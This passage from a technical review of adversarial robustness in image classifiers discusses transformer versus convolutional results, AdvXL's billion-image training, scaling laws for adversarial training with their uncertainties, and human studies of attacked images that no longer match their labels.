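| + heavy augmentation | 46.5% | 47.5% | 39.2% | 44.0% |
| + 300 epochs instead of 50 | 48.6% | 49.5% | 44.0% | 48.1% |

The convolutional stem helped the transformer by 2.6 to 5.2 points, but ConvNeXt by at most one. Some of the transformer's gain after the first row may come from extra training, because Singh and colleagues gave the networks with the new stem 100 more epochs of ordinary training before adversarial training.

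Training had a larger effect. Both networks gained more than 11 points between the first and last rows, without any photographs from outside ImageNet. Starting from an ordinary trained network helps because adversarial training from random weights is difficult and sometimes fails completely. Starting this way also made heavy augmentation usable, whereas ConvNeXt failed to train with that augmentation from random weights.

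Which architecture did better also depended on the training recipe. With convolutional stems, the transformer led ConvNeXt by 2.1 points in the second row and trailed it by 3.5 in the third. ConvNeXt's lead narrowed to 1.4 points in the last row, and it was about the same (56.14% against 54.66%) for larger models with roughly four times as many weights as the small transformer. Singh and colleagues found no clear winner, because ConvNeXt did better against the attacks used in training and the transformer against other types.

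They also found that robust accuracy depends on the size of the test images. Enlarging the images from 224 to 256 pixels on a side raised the large ConvNeXt from 56.1% to 57.3% without retraining, which is surprising because a larger image gives the attacker more values to change by the same amount. The benefit depends on the perturbation budget, and at 8/255 the largest images they tried lowered robust accuracy.

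### Vision transformers on CIFAR

Robust networks trained on ImageNet have not done especially well on CIFAR-10. When Singh and colleagues fine-tuned their large ConvNeXt for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it reached 58.17% robust accuracy, about the same as RobustBench's best model trained without added images. They expected better fine-tuning to improve this.

In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Wu, Song and colleagues instead trained transformers directly for CIFAR, using patches of only 2×2 pixels. They used TRADES and the same 50 million generated images as *Better Diffusion Models*.

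| Network | Weights | Epochs | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | 2,000 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| ViT-B/2 | 85 million | 2,000 | 94.35% | 71.31% |
| ViT-L/2 | 302 million | 2,000 | 94.75% | 72.17% |
| ViT-B/2 | 85 million | 6,000 | 94.92% | 72.52% |
| ViT-L/2 | 302 million | 10,000 | 95.76% | 74.97% |

With equal training, the smaller transformer beat the WideResNet by 0.62 points and the larger one beat it by 1.48. The smaller transformer had less than a third of the WideResNet's weights and used slightly more than half the computation per image. Training the larger transformer for five times as long added 2.80 points, so longer training accounts for most of its total gain over the WideResNet.

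The final result is 1.26 points above Bartoldson's 73.71%. Wu and colleagues note that Bartoldson's WideResNet also trained for 10,000 epochs and had more and better generated images, which makes the comparison favourable to transformers. But the comparison isn't controlled, because the optimisers and other settings differed.

Transformers had probably performed worse on CIFAR because they had too little training data. Wu and colleagues trained ViT-B/2 for 1,000 epochs with different proportions of generated images and tested it with 40 steps of PGD. With only the original photographs, it reached 77.16% clean accuracy and 56.85% robust accuracy. With 90% generated images, these rose to 94.40% and 73.77%. The 77.16% is poor, as the WideResNets of Gowal and colleagues had reached about 85% clean accuracy without added images.

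Transformers also needed a different optimiser. With stochastic gradient descent, which most WideResNets use, ViT-B/2 had a clean accuracy of only 75.06%. Wu and colleagues used the Lion optimiser instead. Switching a WideResNet-28-10 to Lion raised its robust accuracy by only 0.11 points, so the optimiser doesn't explain why the transformers did better than WideResNets.

ViT-L/2 also exceeded the RobustBench records on other benchmarks, reaching 44.07% on CIFAR-100 (the record was 42.66%) and 86.06% on CIFAR-10 with l2 attacks (the record was 84.97%).

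The CIFAR-10 record on RobustBench has not changed since 2024, but Wu and colleagues have reported a higher result, 74.97%. RobustBench's April 2026 ranking can't include their model, which would have been first, so the figure rests on their own AutoAttack run. Ordinary multi-step adversarial training like theirs has usually held up under later attacks.

### How AdvXL trains on a billion images

*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* reports the 71.0% ImageNet result, achieved with a method called AdvXL. The network is a vision transformer with about a billion weights, five times as many as the largest earlier models in the paper's comparison. It was trained on DataComp-1B, a collection of about 1.3 billion web images.

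These images have captions instead of class labels, so AdvXL trains the network to match each image with its caption. A separate text network, which stays fixed, turns captions into vectors. If uᵢ is the vector for image i and vⱼ is the vector for caption j, both scaled to length one, the loss for image i is:

$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{\exp(u_i \cdot v_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j}\exp(u_i \cdot v_j/\tau)}$$

The sum covers all captions in the batch, and τ is learned during training. The loss is low when the image is much closer to its own caption than to the others. AdvXL averages this loss with a second one for matching each caption to its image. The attack changes the image to raise the combined loss, just as PGD normally raises the loss for a class label.

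To reduce the computation that training requires, Wang, Li and colleagues split it into a long stage that uses little compute per image and a short stage that uses more. By default, the first stage uses 112×112-pixel images and one PGD step, and the second uses 224×224-pixel images and three steps. Halving the width and height leaves a quarter as many patches, which cuts the computation by about three-quarters.

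They tested these choices with ViT-B, a smaller transformer, on ImageNet under 20 steps of PGD. Using small images in the first stage lowered robust accuracy from 54.5% to 52.5%. Hiding three-quarters of the patches at random saved the same computation but lowered it to 46.5%, probably because that discards more of the image. Using three attack steps in the first stage instead of one doubled the computation and made no difference.

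The second stage's 20 extra epochs raised robust accuracy by 13.2 points, from the 39.3% the network reached after training only on small images. One-step training can fail completely on its own, but in AdvXL it works as a low-compute first stage before a shorter period of stronger training.

### Separating model size, data and training length

Wang, Li and colleagues then changed the size of the network, the dataset and the length of training. ViT-L and ViT-H are progressively larger transformers, and ImageNet-21K is a larger collection that contains ImageNet. The third column counts an image again each time the network sees it.

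| Network | Dataset | Images seen in the first stage | Robust accuracy (PGD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | ImageNet, 1.28 million | 256 million | 52.5% |
| ViT-L | ImageNet | 256 million | 54.7% |
| ViT-H | ImageNet | 256 million | 54.9% |
| ViT-L | ImageNet-21K, 13 million | 256 million | 56.1% |
| ViT-L | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 58.3% |
| ViT-H | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 60.5% |
| ViT-L | LAION-400M, 400 million | 2.56 billion | 62.2% |
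| ViT-H | DataComp-1B, 1.3 billion | 5.12 billion | 68.2% |

Changing only the dataset from ImageNet to ImageNet-21K raised ViT-L by 1.4 points. Training the model for about three times as long on the larger dataset added another 2.2 points, but on ImageNet alone, longer training brought diminishing gains.

The benefit of a larger network depended on the dataset. Moving from ViT-L to ViT-H added 0.2 points on ImageNet and 2.2 on ImageNet-21K. These comparisons are slightly less controlled, because ViT-H used two attack steps in the first stage instead of one and, on ImageNet-21K, smaller images. The results agree with the CIFAR-10 evidence that large networks need more images to be worthwhile.

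About half of the total gain in the table comes from moving ViT-H from ImageNet-21K to DataComp-1B, which raised robust accuracy by 7.7 points. This step increased the number of distinct images a hundredfold, made training more than six times as long, and replaced class labels with captions. Because all three changed at once, the experiment doesn't show how much a billion different images contribute compared with longer training on fewer.

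Using a billion-weight network made a fairly small difference. After another round of training at a higher resolution, ViT-H reached 69.8% accuracy under AutoAttack, while the billion-weight ViT-g reached 71.0% but took 60% more computation to train. The smaller network therefore had most of the lead over earlier ImageNet models.

AdvXL also gives the most direct evidence on how data affects the choice between transformers and convolutional networks. ConvNeXt was 1.7 points more robust than the transformer when both were trained on ImageNet with the same two-stage recipe, but the transformer was 3.7 points more robust when larger versions of both were trained on LAION-400M. Training on small images may suit transformers better, but the reversal fits Wu's finding that transformers overtake WideResNets on CIFAR-10 once they have millions of generated images.

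AdvXL's developers measured the 71.0% figure themselves, running AutoAttack on the same 5,000 validation images that RobustBench uses. Random variation in a sample of that size is about 0.6 points, far too little to explain the model's lead. AdvXL is absent from the leaderboard, most likely because nobody submitted it. RobustBench's entry rules should not exclude it, since they allow extra training data and a vision transformer is deterministic and has usable gradients.

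## Scaling laws for adversarial training

Larger networks, more training images and longer training each help more when the others increase too, so experiments that change one factor at a time can't show how far increasing all three could raise robust accuracy. A scaling law is a formula that estimates a model's loss from quantities such as these. Researchers fit it to many training runs of feasible size, then use it to decide how to divide a fixed amount of computation between a larger network and more data, or to estimate the result of a run too large to carry out.

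### Fitting the formula

Bartoldson and colleagues trained WideResNets of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million weights, on CIFAR-10 with l-infinity attacks of up to 8/255. They used only generated images for training, between 5 million and 100 million per training set. They used three generators and varied the number of denoising steps to get seven levels of image quality, with FIDs from 1.65 to 35.54. Each network saw almost every image only once, so longer runs used more images.

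They then measured each network's TRADES loss on the CIFAR-10 test set and fitted this formula:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B'}{D^{\beta}} + E'$$

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training images the network processes. The first term is the loss that comes from the network's limited size, and it shrinks towards zero as the network grows. The second term does the same for the limited number of images. E' is the floor, the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and infinitely many images. The floor and B' both depend on image quality:

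$$E' = E\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{\epsilon}, \qquad B' = B\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{\zeta}$$

The fitted values are A = 6.69, B = 9.89, E = 0.48, α = 0.24, β = 0.23, ε = 0.16 and ζ = −0.28. Doubling the network size or the number of images therefore reduces the corresponding term by about 15%. Because ε is positive, worse images raise the floor. The floor is 0.56 for the best generator and would be 0.48 for perfect images (an FID of zero).

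The formula accurately predicted the losses for two sets of images that Bartoldson and colleagues had left out of the fit, but it fitted poorly when they included the worst images. It also underestimated the loss of small networks trained on many good images, so the researchers excluded runs that trained networks with fewer than 100 million weights on more than 10 million such images. Including those runs changed the constants only slightly.

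### A smaller network with the same computation

The cost of a training run, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), follows a simple rule:

$$\mathrm{FLOPs} \approx 7822\,N D$$

Training compute for ordinary language models is usually estimated as 6ND, which is about 1,300 times less per weight and training example than for an adversarially trained WideResNet. Adversarial training with ten PGD steps accounts for a factor of nine. Most of the rest comes from convolutions, which apply the same weights at many positions in the image. A WideResNet uses each weight about 145 times per image on average, while a language model uses each weight about once per token, or piece of text.

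The earlier record network from *Better Diffusion Models*, a WideResNet-70-16, had 267 million weights and processed 100 million images. Under the rule, this takes 7822 × 267 million × 100 million, or about 2.1 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. With the same compute, a WideResNet-82-8 with 79 million weights can process about 338 million images. The table compares the two using the published constants and an FID of 1.65 (the terms are rounded separately).

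| | WideResNet-70-16 | WideResNet-82-8 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 267 million | 79 million |
| Images processed | 100 million | 338 million |
| Loss from limited size | 0.064 | 0.085 |
| Loss from limited data | 0.109 | 0.082 |
| Floor | 0.561 | 0.561 |
| Estimated total loss | 0.733 | 0.728 |

Shrinking the network raises the predicted loss by about 0.022, but the extra images lower it by about 0.027, so the smaller network should do slightly better. When Bartoldson and colleagues trained a WideResNet-82-8 with as much computation as the earlier record, it reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 70.69% for the earlier network. The formula accounts for only about 0.4 of those 0.9 points. The smaller network also trained on more varied images from better generators, whereas the earlier one trained on its 50 million generated images more than once.

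For a fixed amount of computation, the formula gives the lowest loss when α times the first term equals β times the second. The two exponents are nearly equal, so the two terms should be too, and the network and the number of images should grow at about the same rate as computation increases. The earlier record network was too large for the number of images it processed. A developer who wants a model that takes less computation to run can use a network half the best size and reach the same loss with only about 10% more training computation.

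Bartoldson and colleagues also trained a network only on generated images, 300 million of them, showing it each image once. It reached 93.27% clean accuracy and 71.7% robust accuracy. That robust accuracy was higher than any earlier model on the leaderboard had reached under AutoAttack, even though those models had trained on photographs.

### The record run and the predicted plateau

Bartoldson and colleagues set the record with a WideResNet-94-16, which has 366 million weights. They trained it on 500 million samples, mixing one CIFAR-10 photograph with every seven generated images, which came from a pool of 300 million different images. The run used about 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOPs, almost seven times as many as the previous record run, and the model reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack.

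This run also tests the formula, because it used about six times as much computation as the largest run in the fit. To turn a loss into an accuracy, Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a straight line to their results:

$$\mathrm{accuracy} = 1.2575 - 0.7496\,L$$

The accuracy in this equation is measured under 40-step PGD, and is usually about one point higher than accuracy under AutoAttack. For the record run, the formula and the line together give 73.6%, about a point too low. The photographs, which the fit did not include, may explain the difference.

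The same constants give a rough estimate of how much each shortage holds the record model back:

| Change to the record run | Estimated accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|
| none | 73.6% |
| unlimited network size | 78.1% |
| unlimited number of images | 79.3% |
| perfect image quality | 78.0% |
| unlimited size and number of images | 83.7% |
| all three | 89.8% |

No single resource shortage explains most of the errors. With today's best image generator, scaling up training would raise accuracy only to about 84%. Reaching the predicted plateau near 90% would also require perfect generated images. Bartoldson and colleagues attribute the remaining ten points to attacks that change an image so much that people no longer see the labelled class.

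Accuracy would approach this plateau very slowly. Ten times as much computation, if divided well, removes just under a quarter of the loss above the floor. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human accuracy, about 90% in their small study, would take roughly 10³⁰ FLOPs even with unlimited perfect data. That is about 700 million times the computation used in the record run, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024.

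### How far to trust the extrapolation

The runs in the fit range from about 2 × 10¹⁷ to 2.5 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, or three orders of magnitude, and the 10³⁰ estimate extends the curve by more than nine further orders. Near a plateau, a small change in target accuracy greatly changes the compute required. With the published constants, raising accuracy from 88% to 89% takes about 1,200 times as much compute. Those constants give 88.7% at 10³⁰ FLOPs and never more than 89.8%, slightly below the human estimate of 90.46%. The 10³⁰ figure is best read as the compute needed to get close to human accuracy, and it could easily be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

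The height of the plateau is uncertain too. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted their results in three ways, one of which is the formula above. A simpler method draws a power law through the lowest loss that any network reached at each level of computation. A more complicated formula accounts for the possibility that adding more images helps less when the images are poor. The table converts the results of the three fits to accuracies with the same straight line. The last column is for images with an FID of 1.76.

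| Method | Floor with perfect images | Implied plateau | Implied accuracy at 10²⁵ FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law through the best runs | none | none | 88% |
| Formula above | 0.48 | 90% | 80% |
| Formula with a quality limit | 0.52 | 87% | 79% |

The two formulas that include a plateau place it three points apart. The power law has no floor and therefore no plateau, and at 10²⁵ FLOPs it already predicts robustness eight points higher than the main formula does. All three fit the observed runs reasonably well, so the evidence for a plateau comes partly from choosing a formula that includes one.

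The straight line used to convert loss to accuracy adds further uncertainty. It fits the observed networks with an R² of 0.98, but by the formula's estimate none of them had a loss much below 0.73, and the plateau depends on extending the line to 0.48. The line must bend eventually, because it would otherwise pass 100% accuracy at a loss of 0.34. The effect of perfect images is also an extrapolation, since the best generator had an FID of 1.65, and FID is an imperfect guide to how useful images are for training.

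*Skaling* (2026), a study of language models, gives a more specific reason for doubt. It examines formulas that, like the one above, add a size term and a data term. On one set of training runs, the best ratio of data to weights fell as computation grew, with an exponent of about −0.14, but an additive formula fitted to the same runs predicted a slight rise, with an exponent of +0.03.

Bartoldson and colleagues' results show much the same disagreement. In their best runs, the ratio of images to weights scales with compute with an exponent of about −0.13, while their additive formula gives +0.04. They favour the conclusion that networks and datasets should grow at about the same rate. The methods still give fairly similar sizes at the scale of the record run, but at 10³⁰ FLOPs they would differ enormously, and the additive formula may give networks that are much too small.

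The formula also covers only WideResNets trained with TRADES. The transformer that Wu and colleagues trained to 74.97% gives a rough idea of how much the architecture matters. It also processed 500 million samples, but a transformer with such small patches applies each weight about 256 times per image, so the run probably used about one and a half times the computation of the record WideResNet. According to the formula, a WideResNet would need about three times the record run's computation to match the transformer's 1.26-point gain. The transformer may therefore be about twice as efficient, which would be useful but small compared with the gap to 10³⁰. It is unknown whether transformers would also have a different plateau.

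*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) raises another objection, that many attacks succeed more often when the attacker has more computation. A law that fixes the attack at 40 steps of PGD doesn't cover an attacker whose resources grow with the defender's. For CIFAR-10 this probably matters less than the other uncertainties, because stronger attacks have barely lowered the scores of ordinary adversarially trained networks.

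### Computation without more data

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, reached an even more pessimistic result. They trained 320 CIFAR-10 models, covering every combination of four WideResNet sizes, two activation functions, two losses, five numbers of attack steps, two training lengths, and training with or without 1 million generated images. They divided the runs into 19 groups by computation, took the best model in each, and fitted a power law to accuracy under AutoAttack:

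$$\mathrm{accuracy} = C \times \mathrm{FLOPs}^{0.01}$$

With an exponent of 0.01, ten times as much computation multiplies accuracy by only about 1.02, which would raise 60% to 61.4%. Getting from 60% to 70% would take about five million times as much computation.

But *Better Diffusion Models* had already reached 70.69% in 2023 with only about five times the computation of the largest runs in that study. The power law would have predicted a gain of about one point from five times the computation. Its prediction was too low because Debenedetti and colleagues never used more than 1 million generated images or trained for more than 400 epochs. They spent most of their extra computation on larger networks and more attack steps, and kept the data almost fixed. In the formula of Bartoldson and colleagues, the loss from limited data then stays nearly the same, however large the network.

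The power law also fits fairly loosely, with an R² of 0.76 over two orders of magnitude. Their best model reached only 60.14%, and when they tried to repeat a published result of 63.58% with the same network and settings, they got 59.92%. They checked their code against the original descriptions and could not find the cause. If small differences in implementation can lower the result by more than three points, a law fitted to results from one group's training code may not apply to another's.

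In a second, more informative analysis, Debenedetti and colleagues trained a separate statistical model to predict robust accuracy from a run's settings alone. Its predictions were accurate on runs excluded from its training data. Generated images, the choice of loss and the number of weights were the most useful predictors. In runs without generated images, accuracy depended heavily on the choice of loss and on weight averaging. Adding generated images made those choices matter less and network size matter more. They concluded that future work should look for better ways to generate and use extra data.

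### Data and size in models without adversarial training

Adversarial training might be less necessary if training on enough ordinary photographs made models robust. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel et al., 2025) compared 36 vision models from other groups, trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images, almost all without adversarial training. It tested them on ImageNet pictures altered in six ways, including random colour changes, geometric patterns laid over the image, and noise and blur. For each model it measured the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified images that the model got wrong after the change.

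The average success rate fell by 3.2 points for every tenfold increase in training data and by 13.4 points for every tenfold increase in model size. Larger models usually have more training data, so Zimmerli and colleagues also fitted both factors together:

$$\mathrm{ASR} = -0.46\,\log_{10}(\mathrm{images}) - 12.53\,\log_{10}(\mathrm{weights}) + 137.67$$

In this version, ten times as much data lowers the attack success rate by only half a percentage point. The best model, DINOv2-G, had an attack success rate of 10.3% after training on 142 million carefully selected images. Models trained on about 155 times as many web images did almost as well. Zimmerli and colleagues take this as evidence that careful selection can matter more than quantity.

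This result and the CIFAR-10 law, in which data and size matter about equally, don't necessarily conflict, because the two studies measure different things. None of the changes in the 2025 study uses the model's gradients, and most are random or fixed in advance, so they don't search for the worst case. An ordinary network can resist such changes and still score 0% under AutoAttack. The 36 models also differ in architecture, training method and image selection, and the fit can't fully separate the effects of these from those of model size and data quantity. Zimmerli and colleagues acknowledge that someone would have to repeat the study with gradient-based attacks to learn whether the trends still hold.

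### Laws for other datasets and tasks

Nobody seems to have published a comparable law for CIFAR-100 or ImageNet. AdvXL's ImageNet runs can't replace one, because they often differ in several factors at once.

Certified training has a similar need for data. *LipNeXt* (2026) trains networks of up to a billion weights whose output provably cannot change faster than a set rate as the image changes. As the networks grew, clean accuracy kept rising but certified accuracy fell. *LipNeXt* then added generated images, as adversarial training's record holders had done.

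*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) studies how inference-time computation affects the robustness of models that take both images and text. Extra computation added little robustness to a model with only light adversarial training. When the perturbation budget was reduced to 16/255, it noticeably helped both that model and models with no adversarial training. A scaling law based only on training computation would miss this effect, which seems to depend on the attacked images staying close to the model's training data.

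For text classifiers, the computation needed for adversarial training may grow more slowly than model size. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) reanalysed public results for Pythia language models adversarially trained to classify text. The computation needed to bring the attack success rate below 10% grew as the number of weights to the power of 0.60 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.78). At that rate, a model ten times as large would need only about four times as much computation to reach the same target. However, the training recipe varied with model size, so the exponent may partly reflect the recipe.

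## Human studies and images that no longer match their labels

A robustness benchmark counts a prediction as wrong whenever it differs from the label of the original photograph. This is fair only if the attacked image still shows what the label names. If an attack turns a horse into something any viewer would call a dog, a classifier that reasonably answers "dog" is marked wrong, so 100% is the wrong target. Bartoldson and colleagues suspected this was happening because their scaling law levelled off near 90%, so they examined the images that had fooled their record-setting model.

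### Three people, GPT-4 and 2,629 images

Under AutoAttack, the record model classified 7,371 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Three members of the research team assigned each of the other 2,629 attacked images to one of the ten classes, at their own pace, and marked their confidence as low or high. GPT-4, an OpenAI model that accepts images as well as text, did the same task. The three people then labelled the original versions of those images.

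On average, the people got about 1,675 of the attacked images right (64%), while GPT-4 got 1,160 (44%). Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would also have been right about all 7,371 images that the model classified correctly, although none of the participants looked at those:

$$\frac{7371 + 1675}{10000} \approx 90.46\%$$

They then divided the 2,629 images into 1,902 valid and 727 invalid ones. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four participants (GPT-4 included) labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. A single correct but unsure answer was not enough, because a random guess among ten classes is right a tenth of the time.

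Removing the 727 invalid images leaves 9,273 in the test set and raises the model's score to 7,371/9,273, or 79.49%. On average, people correctly labelled about 1,574 of the 1,902 valid images they were shown. Adding the 7,371 images the model got right gives a human score of (7,371 + 1,574)/9,273, or 96.46%.

| | All images | Without invalid images |
|---|---|---|
| Record model | 73.71% | 79.49% |
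| Model's correct answers plus the average person's | 90.46% | 96.46% |
| Difference | 16.75 points | 16.97 points |

Removing the invalid images raises both figures by about six points, so the model gets no closer to the human estimate. Invalid images also account for only 28% of the model's errors. In the other 72%, at least one person or GPT-4 could still recognise the labelled class.

### Deceptive and ambiguous images

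Bartoldson and colleagues call 39% of the invalid images (about 284) deceptive. These show a recognisable object of the wrong class, and most participants gave the same wrong answer as the model. In one example, a horse looks like a dog after the attack. The other invalid images are ambiguous, with no clear object. One participant said the attack sometimes blurred part of the object into the background.

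AutoAttack searches only for changes that make the network fail, regardless of whether they alter what a person sees. An ordinary network fails on faint patterns that mean nothing to people, so the attack does not need to alter the visible object. Adversarial training makes the network resistant to many of these patterns, and the changes that still work are more likely to alter edges and textures that people also use. The low resolution of CIFAR-10 probably helps the attack, since a horse's head may occupy only a few dozen pixels.

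Images can also stop matching their labels during training. Bartoldson and colleagues show a horse that looks partly like a dog after the ten-step PGD attack used in training. The network then learns to label such an image a horse, which may be wrong. They suggest removing invalid images from training too, but did not measure how common such images are in training.

### Weaknesses in the human estimate

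The study tested only three people, all from the group that had built the model. They knew the dataset and that the images had been attacked. Other people might do better or worse, and a sample this small can't show how much people vary.

Around a third of the participants' errors on the attacked images might have occurred without the attack. They got about 954 of the attacked images wrong, and their average accuracy was 25% lower on those images than on the originals. Depending on whether that drop is relative or in percentage points, they got 85% to 89% of the originals right and roughly 300 to 400 wrong.

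The model misclassifies 632 of the test images without any attack, and AutoAttack normally leaves such images unchanged, so about a quarter of the 2,629 images were probably ordinary photographs. Some of the 727 invalid images may therefore have been hard to recognise or badly labelled before any attack.

As Bartoldson and colleagues point out, the 90.46% also does not measure human accuracy under attack, because the images people saw were designed to fool the network. People faced only a transfer attack. An attack aimed directly at human vision might reduce their accuracy much more, but nobody can compute gradients through a person's visual system to find out.

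The calculation also favours whoever classifies the images after the model. Someone who guessed at random on all 2,629 images would get about 263 right and score 76.3%, higher than the model. GPT-4 scores 85.31% by the same method, but this doesn't mean it is more robust than the record model, because the attack never targeted GPT-4.

The close match between 90.46% and the scaling law's plateau is therefore weak evidence for a limit at 90%, especially since the plateau is a long extrapolation.

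### How people respond to attacks on different networks

Earlier experiments used larger images and mostly tested attacks on ordinary networks. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, attacked ten ImageNet networks at once. Their main test used changes of 32/255, four times the CIFAR-10 budget. They added a layer that blurred the image roughly as the eye does, so the attack could not rely on details people can't see.

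Elsayed and colleagues showed 38 participants each image for about 65 milliseconds, then flashed patterns to interrupt further processing. Participants chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. As a control, the researchers added the same adversarial changes upside down, which kept their strength but removed their fit with the image. Participants made more mistakes with the real attack than with the control.

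In another test, with slightly larger changes of 40/255, neither of the two answers offered was correct. For example, a participant might see an airplane altered to make the networks classify it as a dog, and have to choose between cat and dog. Participants chose the attacker's class more often than chance, so the attack did more than make the image harder to see. But people with unlimited time could generally still recognise the original class.

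*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) studied smaller changes, from 2/255 to 16/255, with no time limit. People saw two altered versions of the same photograph and were asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. In one version of the test, with changes of 2/255, they chose the image altered towards the class in the question 52% of the time, against 50% by chance. A network that the attack had not targeted did so 85.3% of the time. When people had to name what a single image showed, they made few errors even at 16/255.

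Agreement between people and networks can also come from the design of an experiment. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found that this agreement was weak and varied widely from person to person and image to image. It fell almost to chance once they controlled for factors such as the choice of images and the answer options. People often seemed to guess from superficial features such as colour.

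In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) tested whether adversarially training a network changes how attacks on it affect people. They attacked ordinary and adversarially trained versions of a ResNet-50 and showed the resulting images to 119 people for 200 milliseconds each. With an l2 budget of 30, attacks on the ordinary network hardly affected people's answers, while attacks on a network trained at an l2 budget of 3 changed about 90% of them. When an attack targeted one of the nine classes, people chose that class 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance.

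Viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference, so the short exposure probably doesn't explain the result. But the changes were large. An l2 budget of 30 on a 224 by 224 pixel image allows a typical change of about 20 brightness levels per value, compared with at most 4 on the ImageNet benchmark and 8 on CIFAR-10. The experiment therefore shows that attacks on robust networks can change what people see, but not that they do so on the ImageNet benchmark.

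| Study | Network attacked | Budget | Viewing time | Effect on people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elsayed and colleagues | ten ImageNet networks | 32/255 | about 65 ms | more errors |
| Veerabadran and colleagues | several ImageNet networks | 2/255 to 16/255 | unlimited | slight bias, few errors |
| Gaziv and colleagues | ordinary ResNet-50 | l2 of 30 | 200 ms | almost none |
| Gaziv and colleagues | robust ResNet-50 | l2 of 30 | 200 ms | about 90% of answers changed |
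| Bartoldson and colleagues | record CIFAR-10 model | 8/255 | unlimited | accuracy 25% lower on images that fooled the model |

The share of invalid images therefore depends on the model as well as the budget, but it does not necessarily keep rising as models become more robust. Gaziv and colleagues found that attacks on a network trained at an l2 budget of 10 affected people somewhat less than attacks on the one trained at 3. They also found that images had to be changed about twice as much to alter people's answers as often as those of a second robust network, so people were still more robust than that network.

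Brain research gives some support for a similarity between robust networks and biological vision. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, found that units in adversarially trained networks and individual recording sites in monkey visual cortex are about equally sensitive to small targeted changes in an image. This doesn't mean that monkeys would misidentify the images, since recognition depends on many neurons together.

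### Where robust networks and people still differ

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, found large differences between how robust networks and people classify images. If the networks classified images just as people do, most of their remaining errors would be on invalid images. The researchers searched a generative model for images that one robust ImageNet classifier confidently assigned to one class and a second robust classifier assigned to another. They made 1,008 such images using four classifiers, and ten people chose between the two classes for each image.

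Each classifier agreed with people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. The average had to be 50%, because the two classifiers always disagreed and one of them always matched the person's choice. But a classifier with human-like judgement could have matched people in most of these disagreements, and none did. Other participants' answers predicted a person's choice at least 85% of the time, so the images were not simply too confusing for people to judge consistently.

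Reznik and colleagues then tested 17 robust models from RobustBench that they had not used to make the images. The models agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The more robust models did not agree with people noticeably more often.

The benchmark's threat model covers only small alterations of photographs, so disagreements on these images don't count as failures under it. But they show that a high robustness score is a poor guide to whether a model classifies images as people do. A future model could reach 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and still make different mistakes from a person.

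### Proposals for a better target

The simplest proposal is to remove invalid images from the benchmark, as Bartoldson and colleagues did to get 79.49%, but their list of 727 images depends on their own model. If another model, like theirs, classified 7,371 attacked images correctly, but 300 of those were on the list, removing the list would leave it with 7,071 correct out of 9,273, or 76.3%. It would score about three points lower than their model, even though the two were equally robust on the full benchmark.

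Making a new list for each model avoids this problem but creates another. An attack stops once it fools the model, whether or not people can still recognise the image. The same photograph might have a different adversarial example, within the same budget, that fools the model but not people. Removing the photograph would then leave out a real failure, so 79.49% may be too high.

Another option is to keep every image and accept the answer that people give. *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (2017) did something similar on ImageNet, counting a prediction as correct if at least four of five raters agreed that it fit the image. Raters accepted 22.01% of the networks' predictions on attacked images, because the predicted object was often easy to find in the image. If the majority's answer counted as correct, Bartoldson's model would get credit for the roughly 284 deceptive images and score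 about 76.5%. The ambiguous images would still count as errors, although they have no good answer.

A smaller perturbation budget would probably reduce the number of invalid images, but nobody seems to have measured by how much. It would also hide real failures by making the benchmark easier on images that people can still recognise. No single budget suits every image. Elsayed and colleagues found a cat photograph, already rather dog-like, that looked more like a dog after a change of only 8/255, while most of their images remained recognisable at 32/255.

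A perturbation budget could instead be based on which changes people notice. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) asked 330 people whether they could spot changes of between 1/255 and 8/255. But people who notice a change can often still recognise the object, as they do in a visibly damaged photograph.

Perceptual measures are meant to reflect human judgement more closely than pixel distances do. *GreedyFool* (2020) used several measures based on human vision to guide its attack, and 60 people rated the results as more similar to the originals than those of other pixel-based attacks. Similarity is still only a proxy for whether the label fits the image. A small change to an animal's head may alter its apparent species, while a large change to the background may not affect it.

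*Assessing Robustness via Score-Based Adversarial Image Generation* (2023) uses a generative model to keep altered images realistic. The altered images had an average l2 change of 0.68, above the usual budget of 0.5, and 60 people labelled them to check that the original class was still visible. Such attacks can find failures that a fixed budget excludes, but the results depend on the generator as well as the classifier.

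Bartoldson and colleagues would prefer attacks that produce only valid images, but such attacks would need an automatic check for validity, and any such check is itself a classifier that the attack might fool. GPT-4 would have been a poor choice, since it recognised only 44% of the images in their study, while people recognised 64%. Newer models may do better, but someone would still have to compare their judgements with people's on images designed to deceive the models.

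## What proofs say about the limits

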